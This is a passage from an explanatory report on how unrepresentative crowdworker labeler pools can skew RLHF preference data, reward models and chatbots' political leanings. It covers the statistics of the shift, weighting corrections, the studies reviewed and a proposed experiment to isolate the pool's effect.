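In the Bradley–Terry model, if *d* is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, then:

probability that a labeler prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a larger gap means a more lopsided choice. If a share *P* of labelers chose A, the average penalty that training tries to minimize is:

loss = *P* × ln(1 + e^(−*d*)) + (1 − *P*) × ln(1 + e^*d*)

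This is smallest when the model's probability equals *P*, which happens at:

*d* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

The pool's 57.5 percent gives a gap of about +0.30, so a reward model trained on the pool scores A higher. The population's 48.3 percent gives a gap of about −0.07, so a model trained on the population would score B higher. With the 5-point difference between groups, the gaps are −0.29 for the pool and −0.35 for the population, and both models score B higher.

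Training the language model can enlarge the difference. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for a language model that has fully adapted to its reward model, subject to the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point:

new odds of writing A instead of B = old odds × e^(*βd*)

The developer sets *β*, and a higher value means a weaker penalty. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained directly on comparisons with a setting equivalent to *β* = 10. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the pool's scores at that setting would make it choose A about 95 percent of the time, and the population's scores about 34 percent. A 9-point difference in preferences would become a 61-point difference in output. Real training stops short of the full adjustment,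 so the actual difference would probably be smaller.

Majority voting also enlarges the shift. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce several labelers' choices to one majority label before training. A majority of three labelers drawn at random from the pool prefers A about 61 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for three people from the population, so the gap grows from 9 points to nearly 14. With hundreds of labelers from the pool per prompt, the majority label would almost always be A.

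With more than two candidate responses, the standard method ranks each one by its Borda score, the average probability that people prefer it to another candidate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for labelers with differing preferences. The shift formula still works, but *a* and *b* become averages over the other candidates. Suppose A has ten competitors, and liberals and everyone else differ by 30 points on only two of them. The average difference is then 6 points, so A's score shifts by about 1.8 points.

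That result depends on which responses the developer samples. If eight of the ten competitors were near-copies of the disputed ones, the average difference would be 24 points and the shift about 7.3. Near-copies are common because language models often write the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

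These calculations treat each prompt separately, while a real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Shifts on one subject may therefore spread to other subjects or be outweighed by them. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a simple reward model can reverse a preference that every labeler shares, because it must also fit many other comparisons. The shift formula is exact for the labels but only a rough guide to the trained model's scores.

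### Why more comparisons from the same pool don't help

A larger dataset reduces random error, which comes from chance in who answers, but it doesn't reduce the shift, because each new batch of labelers has the same skew.

Suppose 100 workers from the example pool each judge the pair once. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around 57.5 percent runs from about 48 to 67 percent, which barely includes the population's 48.3 percent. With 10,000 workers, the interval runs from 56.6 to 58.5 percent and excludes the population's figure. The larger sample gives a precise estimate of the pool's preference, but a developer who mistook it for the public's preference would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

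Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity for the error of any sample's average, random or not:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample. *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, which is close to 0.5 when people split almost evenly between A and B. *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and preferring A. Random sampling keeps *ρ* extremely close to zero because a person's opinion then doesn't affect whether they are in the sample.

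A tiny correlation can cause a large error. With 10,000 labelers and a population of 250 million adults, *f* is 0.00004 and the middle term is about 158, so a *ρ* of only 0.0012 produces the 9.2-point error. For a chatbot meant to serve a billion people, half that correlation would produce the same error.

The identity also gives an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose average would have the same expected squared error. When the sample is a small part of the population, this is roughly *σ*² divided by the squared error. In the example it is about 30, so ten thousand comparisons from the skewed pool give about as accurate an estimate of the public's preference on this pair as 30 from random members of the public.

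Adding labelers barely changes that number. Because *f* is in the denominator, a larger *f* would reduce the error if *ρ* stayed the same, but *ρ* grows too when the extra labelers come from the same skewed pool. With 100,000 labelers, *ρ* would be about 0.0037, and the error would still be 9.2 points.

Meng estimated *ρ* for the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large online survey and supporting Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1 percent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than those from a random sample of 400. Meng warns that larger datasets make people more confident in wrong estimates.

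Vaccination surveys had the same problem in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared official counts of first doses with two surveys, one on Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week and one by the Census Bureau with about 75,000. Both overestimated uptake, and the Facebook survey was further off despite being larger.

A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that Meng's framework covers only errors in who is in the sample and assumes that the recorded answers are accurate. Careless clicking or a misleading question would add a separate error. The objection is fair and also applies to preference labels, but it gives no reason to think that a larger sample from the same pool would fix the skew.

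A developer can't calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on people outside it. The developer needs outside information, such as the same comparisons from a probability sample. A standard accuracy test won't reveal the problem if its comparisons come from the same labelers. In the example, a reward model that scores A higher would agree with 57.5 percent of the pool's held-out choices. One that scores B higher, matching the public's preference, would agree with only 42.5 percent, so the developer would reject it.

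### Counting comparisons instead of people

When workloads are uneven, *q* should be a group's share of the comparisons, not of the labelers. If liberals make up a share *h* of the labelers and each makes *k* times as many comparisons as anyone else, their share of the comparisons is:

*q* = *hk* / (*hk* + 1 − *h*)

Suppose a developer recruits a balanced group, 27.8 percent liberal, but each liberal makes three times as many comparisons as each of the others. Liberals then make 53.6 percent of the comparisons. With the same assumed preferences as before, the share for A rises from 48.3 to 56.1 percent, which turns a minority for A into a majority.

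Unequal workloads can also hide a skew in the pool. If 58.4 percent of labelers are liberal but each makes a third as many comparisons as a non-liberal labeler, liberals make about 32 percent of the comparisons. The share for A is then 49.6 percent, close to the public's.

Even if workload is unrelated to politics, relying on a few busy people makes an accidental skew more likely. Suppose that 20 of 100 randomly chosen labelers share 80 percent of the work equally and the other 80 share the rest. The effective number of labelers is about 31, using the same formula that measures the precision lost to weighting. The liberal share of the comparisons would typically differ from the population's by about 8 points, compared with 4 or 5 if everyone did the same amount. An 8-point difference would shift the result in the example by about 2.4 points.

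Sana and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its labeler made, a rule they call "one person, one voice". Someone with 500 comparisons then has the same total influence as someone with 20. But each comparison from the person with 20 counts 25 times as much, so a few careless clicks by that person distort the results more.

### What weighting can and can't repair

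The shift formula assumed that liberals on the platform choose like liberals elsewhere, and likewise for everyone else. Without that assumption, let *a*′ and *b*′ be the two groups' preference rates on the platform. The total error becomes:

error = (*q* − *p*)(*a* − *b*) + *q*(*a*′ − *a*) + (1 − *q*)(*b*′ − *b*)

The first term comes from the mix of groups, and the other two come from platform workers choosing differently from similar people outside the platform. Weighting the groups to their population shares sets *q* equal to *p*, which removes the first term but leaves the differences within each group. How well weighting works depends on which of three situations the developer is in.

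If ideology is the only relevant difference between the labelers and the public, and the developer has recorded it, weighting corrects the skew. Each liberal counts as 0.278/0.584, or about 0.48 of a person, and everyone else as 0.722/0.416, or about 1.74. The weighted share for A is 48.3 percent, the same as the public's. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample from 10,000 labelers to about 7,200, a worthwhile trade for removing a 9-point error.

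Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this kind of correction by simulation. They started with real judgments of whether 3,000 tweets were offensive and invented two equally common types of people. One type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than average to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. In their most skewed dataset, the less easily offended type made 9 of every 12 judgments. With the largest difference between types, the shift formula gives an error of 15 points for a typical disputed tweet.

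Models trained on the skewed data were poorly calibrated, with predicted probabilities further from the share of people who found a tweet offensive. But they were about as accurate as the other models at the yes-or-no question, presumably because most tweets were not close to an even split. Counting the underrepresented type's judgments twice fixed the calibration. For hate speech, the same correction helped on the ambiguous tweets but not across all tweets, perhaps because hate speech was rare. By design, type was the only thing that mattered in the simulation, which is the best possible case for weighting.

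Sana and colleagues tried weighting on real preferences, using 57,750 comparisons derived from the ratings of 1,394 people in PRISM. They weighted the comparisons toward US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An AI judge ranked the models' answers by how well they followed principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on. The model trained with weights beat the one trained without them 52 percent of the time (confidence interval 50.6 to 53.4). This small gain combines the effects of demographic weighting and of giving each person an equal voice, since the unweighted model had neither correction.

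A model trained only on a balanced panel of 145 people did better, beating the unweighted model 62 percent of the time. This is surprising because the researchers proved that their weights reproduce the average result of drawing many such panels. The larger gain may therefore come from the particular panel they drew, or from training on its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times over. Shorter training did not change the ranking, which is some evidence against the second explanation. Only 56 of the 145 people lived in the United States, so the panel represented the country less well than its balancing suggests.

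**The skew is on an unrecorded trait.** Sana and colleagues didn't weight on ideology. A developer who has no record of it can weight only on recorded traits, which may be poor proxies. Suppose that 60 percent of the example pool hold degrees, compared with 35 percent of the public, and that 62 percent of the pool's graduates and 53 percent of its other members are liberal. Weighting on education lowers the liberal share only from 58.4 to about 56.2 percent. The error falls from 9.2 points to 8.5, and the reward model still scores A higher.

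Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits it uses are related to the answers. Meng adds that people who create weights rarely know each person's true chance of being in the sample, so some correlation between being in the sample and opinion nearly always remains. Weights that vary a lot without reducing that correlation increase the error.

**Experience has changed every labeler's judgment.** Practiced labelers may choose differently from people who have never done the task, whatever their politics. If long experience makes both groups 5 points more likely to prefer A, 75 percent of liberal labelers and 45 percent of the others choose it, and the pool's share is 62.5 percent. Weighting on ideology lowers that to 53.3 percent, but the public's share is still 48.3 percent. Both groups in the pool are 5 points too high, so matching the public's ideological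 mix cannot remove the error.

| Situation | Pool | After weighting | Public | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology recorded | 57.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 0 points |
| Ideology unrecorded, weighted on education | 57.5% | 56.8% | 48.3% | 8.5 points |
| Experience adds 5 points, weighted on ideology | 62.5% | 53.3% | 48.3% | 5 points |

A developer could record experience and weight on that instead. But almost nobody in the general public has labeled thousands of responses, so matching the public would mean giving nearly all the weight to newcomers. If newcomers were 5 percent of the labelers, the developer would in effect be discarding the labels from the other 95 percent. Recruiting more newcomers would be simpler.

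Working conditions could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that sustained stress might push many labelers' choices in the same direction, for example if they alternate between comparing responses and reviewing disturbing material. Averaging would not remove these shared errors, and checks based on agreement between labelers would miss them because the labelers would still agree with each other. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderation, so it is uncertain how often this happens in preference labeling.

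### What pooled comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a labeler's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it. Once a developer pools the comparisons and discards the labelers' identities, the data no longer show which groups disagreed.

The loss is serious because the same total is consistent with very different public preferences. A result of 57.5 percent for A could mean that 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else prefer it, or that 57.5 percent of each group do, in which case the skew has not affected the result. If only the total and the liberal shares of the pool and the public are known, the public's preference for A could be anywhere from 27 to 80 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral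 human preference, because the resulting score depends on who took part and how the method combined their choices.

Pooled comparisons also don't record how strongly people hold their preferences, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but a serious loss for students who need the money. Weighting by income would help only if it gave low-income students a majority on this question.

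Collecting more information from each person can help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when labelers differ, developers can't identify the underlying mix of preferences from choices between two responses and need rankings of three or more. Halpern and colleagues describe other results showing that two comparisons from each labeler are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. Both approaches require the developer to keep each person's choices together.

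Standard training also treats a response that divides labelers much like one that most of them prefer. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that after developers combine the labels, models get the same reward for a decisive choice whether labelers mostly agreed or were split. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In their test on Anthropic's data, it detected conflicts between comparisons made for helpfulness and those made for harmlessness, without information about which were which. A developer could use such a model to find prompts on which labelers disagree, but would still need to know the labelers' traits to tell whether a skew decided the result.

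## Whether trained models show the platforms' skew

Some language models tuned on human feedback give answers that resemble those of liberal, educated and less religious Americans, which is roughly the profile of workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The labelers may be part of the reason, but some models lean left before any labeler has judged their responses, and reward models can lean left after training on plain facts. Experiments show that raters' politics can change a trained model, but nobody seems to have published a test that compares a platform's labelers with a random sample of the public.

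### Survey questions put to language models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They labeled the answer options with letters and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They set refusals aside and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. This produced a distribution of answers for each model on every question, like the distribution in a survey.

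They compared each model's spread with the answers of the public and of 60 groups, such as liberals or people over 65, using this score:

match = average over all questions of 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of options. *W*, the Wasserstein distance, is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal", and a model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the next of four options. *W* is then one step out of a possible three, so the score is 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

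Four of the nine were base models, trained only to predict text. Developers had tuned the other five with human feedback. The table gives the scores for one model of each kind from each company.

| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI base (davinci) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| OpenAI tuned (text-davinci-003) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
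| AI21 base (j1-grande) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| AI21 tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's base model matched conservatives and liberals equally well, while its tuned model matched liberals and people with high incomes better. But the tuned model matched every group worse than the base model did, scoring 0.053 lower for liberals and 0.090 lower for conservatives. One reason is that it typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, such as approving of President Biden, while liberals disagree with one another.

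AI21's base and tuned models hardly differed. The tuned one still matched moderates and people with low incomes best, so tuning on human feedback doesn't always produce the OpenAI pattern. But Santurkar and colleagues warned that AI21's supposed base model might already have had some tuning, which would hide the effect of tuning.

Santurkar and colleagues noted that OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups resembling the young, educated contractors in the InstructGPT survey. The models matched people over 65 poorly, and almost none of the contractors were that old. This is only weak evidence that labelers passed on their opinions. Few of the contractors who gave a nationality were American, and nobody knows whether Filipino or Bangladeshi graduates would answer Pew's questions as American liberals do. On questions about religion, two of the tuned models were closest to conservatives, which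 one would not expect from secular labelers. The researchers cautioned that their method could not determine who the labelers were, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models.

### Leanings in reward models

Reward models are a better place to look for labelers' influence, because developers train them directly on labelers' choices. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic. They scored the statements with three public reward models trained on standard preference data. All three models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the largest model had the largest gap.

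Liberal labelers may not fully explain the result, because it also appeared in most of the reward models that the researchers trained on data about truth instead of preferences. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets of true and false answers or statements, covering school science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. They first removed the little political content they found (about 2 percent of one dataset and less than 1 percent of the others). Eleven of the 12 models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

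No labeler had expressed a political preference in that data, so a left-leaning reward model does not by itself show that liberal labelers trained it. Fulay and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned a stylistic feature, such as false and right-leaning statements both using more negatives. A simple model of word patterns supported this explanation for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets, and the researchers left the cause open. The lean also depended on the topic, with both kinds of reward model scoring right-leaning statements higher on taxes and left-leaning ones higher on renewable energy.

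The experiment doesn't show how much of the lean in ordinary reward models would remain without labelers, because reward models score on different scales. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a more factual tone, although the researchers asked it to keep style and length similar.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found almost the opposite of the platforms' profile. Elle had seven public reward models score every possible answer to survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models best matched people in the South with less education. The seven models apparently included two of the three that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left.

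The scoring method may explain much of this conflict. Suppose a reward model gives each of four options 25 percent. Under the Wasserstein score, which Elle also used for these questions, it would get 0.83 against a group that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but only 0.63 against a group that splits 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A model with no preference among the options will therefore seem closest to the group whose answers are most evenly spread. If less educated Americans' answers are more evenly spread, both Elle's reward models and the base models tested by Santurkar and colleagues could match them without reflecting their views. Neither result is good evidence about who labeled the data.

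### The text models learn from

Models learn from a huge amount of text before any labeler sees their responses. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues used language models to classify samples from six public training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. In the four datasets for initial training, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The two datasets for tuning OLMo 3, an open model, had ratios of 6.3 and 4.5 to 1, although political documents were rarer in them.

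The researchers also compared the models' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the positions in their training data. The average correlation was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions on these issues, and tuning raised the correlation only from about 0.91 to at most 0.96. This suggests much of the political pattern was there before anyone used preference data.

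That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on eight issues, and the initial training datasets were so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's answers would probably have matched another model's training text almost as well. The classifiers might also have been politically biased. But for three of the datasets, the researchers found the same imbalance by counting news articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, without using a model to judge the text.

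Studies that compare base models with tuned ones disagree about how much tuning adds to political lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' policy recommendations also lean left, but generally less than chat models' do. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions and sometimes reversed the lean, for example on stay-at-home parenting. Base models often continue a question instead of answering it, so some of the disagreement may come from how researchers get answers from them.

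Tuning on nonpolitical preferences can also change a model's political answers. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to favor coastal sports teams and another to favor Southern ones. Both copies' political answers differed considerably from the original model's. The two copies usually gave similar answers, with no clear lean, although Terry had expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

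The base model also affects what a reward model learns from labelers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then levelled off. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

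These values are not the same as party politics, and the experiment used models of only two or three billion parameters. Still, the labelers' choices were identical in both arms, so they can't explain the difference. A developer who attributes a gap between two companies' models to their labelers could easily be seeing the effect of different base models.

### Written rules and feedback from other models

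Developers also tell their models how to handle politics. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that tuned models gave neutral answers to political questions more often than their base versions. The share rose from 3 to 22 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11 percent for Llama and from 5 to 16 percent for Qwen. Liberal labelers would have little reason to favor neutral answers, but a company might want to avoid taking sides, so the developers' rules are the more likely cause, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

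An instruction can reduce a model's perceived political slant without changing its training or any labels used in it. Political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare the political slant of anonymized responses from 24 models. They also tested a short prompt telling the models to be neutral. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the prompt significantly reduced the left lean that people perceived, particularly among Republicans.

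A third source is feedback from other AI models. Some developers have a model judge responses against written principles, so the judge's leanings can enter the training data even when no crowdworker is involved. UltraRM, which had the largest left lean of the three ordinary reward models in the study by Fulay and colleagues, learned partly from GPT-4's ratings. The work on Community Alignment showed that an AI judge's choices can shift a model's values. It is unclear how much of a commercial model's lean comes from AI feedback, because companies seldom publish their mix of human and AI judgments.

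### Slant in finished chatbots

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected 180,126 judgments on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Stanford GSB reports that users saw nearly every model's response as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Users rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

OpenAI's own figures are much more reassuring. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the responses for faults such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed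 signs of political bias.

The two sets of results can both be right. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so bias could be very rare among all responses and still common among answers to 30 divisive questions. The users also judged models older than GPT-5.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. In the company's automated test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). The ranking depends partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's grades with GPT-5's on 250 prompts and finds that they disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a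 pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

These scores describe models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Companies also had a commercial reason to publish good results, since the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" at the time (Fortune, 2025). Even-handedness is also different from the match score in the survey research. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both sides of the abortion debate and still choose the liberal answer when it must pick one on a multiple-choice question.

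A finished chatbot combines the effects of its training text, the labelers, the company's rules and any AI feedback, so even a perfect measure of its slant couldn't show how much came from the labelers. To measure the labelers' effect, researchers have to change the labelers and keep everything else the same.

### Experiments that change the raters' politics

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on responses to 500 survey questions, using feedback from simulated raters. One copy got feedback from a group that was 90 percent Democratic and 10 percent Republican, and the other got the reverse. Each simulated rater chose the response whose answer was most popular among their party in Pew's surveys.

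The researchers then tested the copies on 160 new questions that divided the parties. The two copies of Qwen gave different answers to 41 percent of the questions, compared with 21 percent for GPT-OSS and 12 percent for Mistral. Some differences could be due to chance in training, but in all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. For Qwen, this difference remained on policy areas that the researchers had left out of training.

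Feedback from a politically skewed group can therefore change a model's politics, but the experiment exaggerates the likely effect of a real platform. This is because every simulated Democrat agreed with the most popular Democratic answer, and the groups' party mix differed by 80 percentage points. A gentler training method also cut the share of differing answers to 3 percent for Qwen and 4 percent for Mistral.

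A smaller test by Törnberg and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect of a more realistic skew. They replaced part of each group's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. With three quarters replaced, the partisan difference between the two sets of feedback was about 20 points, and the copies disagreed on 10.0 percent of questions. With all of it replaced, the copies still disagreed on 3.8 percent, presumably by chance. Among people who named a major party in the survey by Chandler and colleagues, Democrats made up 69 percent of Mechanical Turk workers and 53 percent of the national benchmark, a 16-point difference. A skew of that size might change around 5 or 6 in every 100 answers to very divisive questions. This estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because the researchers ran each condition once, on a very small model with simulated raters.

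Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with real people, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate responses to prompts about gender. They then trained separate copies of seven models on liberals' ratings and on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. This produced the 0.049 difference in emotional awareness mentioned earlier. If the effect were proportional to the liberal share of the raters, a 31-point skew like Mechanical Turk's in 2013 would produce a difference of about 0.015.

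Other choices by the developer may matter more than the raters' politics. In the same study, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. That difference is larger than the one between liberal and conservative raters, although the two were measured on different qualities of the responses.

Ali and colleagues found that raters' politics can affect a model's tone, but they didn't test the models' political positions. All their raters came from one platform, so the study can't show whether Prolific's liberals and conservatives together would train a different model than the American public would.

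### A test that would isolate the pool

To measure the effect of a platform's skew, a developer would recruit one group of labelers from the platform and another from a probability sample of the public. Both groups would compare the same pairs of responses under the same instructions, and each person would make the same number of comparisons. The developer would then train a copy of the same base model on each group's choices, keeping the settings and any written rules or AI feedback the same.

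The developer would also need a second group from the same platform, because two models trained on different people's choices will differ somewhat by chance. Comparing the models trained on the two platform groups would show how large that difference is. Training each model several times from different random starting points would make the developer less likely to mistake random variation for a political difference.

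The labelers' choices would be informative even before training. In the earlier example of a divisive pair, the platform's workers and the public differed by 9.2 points. An 80 percent chance of detecting that gap would take about 460 people in each group. The milder example, with a gap of 1.5 points, would take about 17,000 in each. The developer could use fewer people by averaging over many pairs, but a test of mostly ordinary prompts could easily miss a political effect.

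After training, the developer could ask the models held-out questions about politics and religion and have them write open-ended responses on both subjects. A new probability sample of the public could compare the open-ended responses without knowing which group had trained each model. This would show whether the public preferred the model trained by its own members, which a test of political positions alone can't show.

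A difference between the platform and public arms would not prove that politics caused it, because platform workers also have more experience with online tasks and AI. The developer could train another model on the platform workers' choices, weighted to match the public's mix of ideology, religion, age and education. If that model behaved like the one trained on the public's choices, those traits would explain most of the difference. If it didn't, experience or some other trait would be a more likely cause, and recruiting more conservatives from the same platform would probably not fix the problem.
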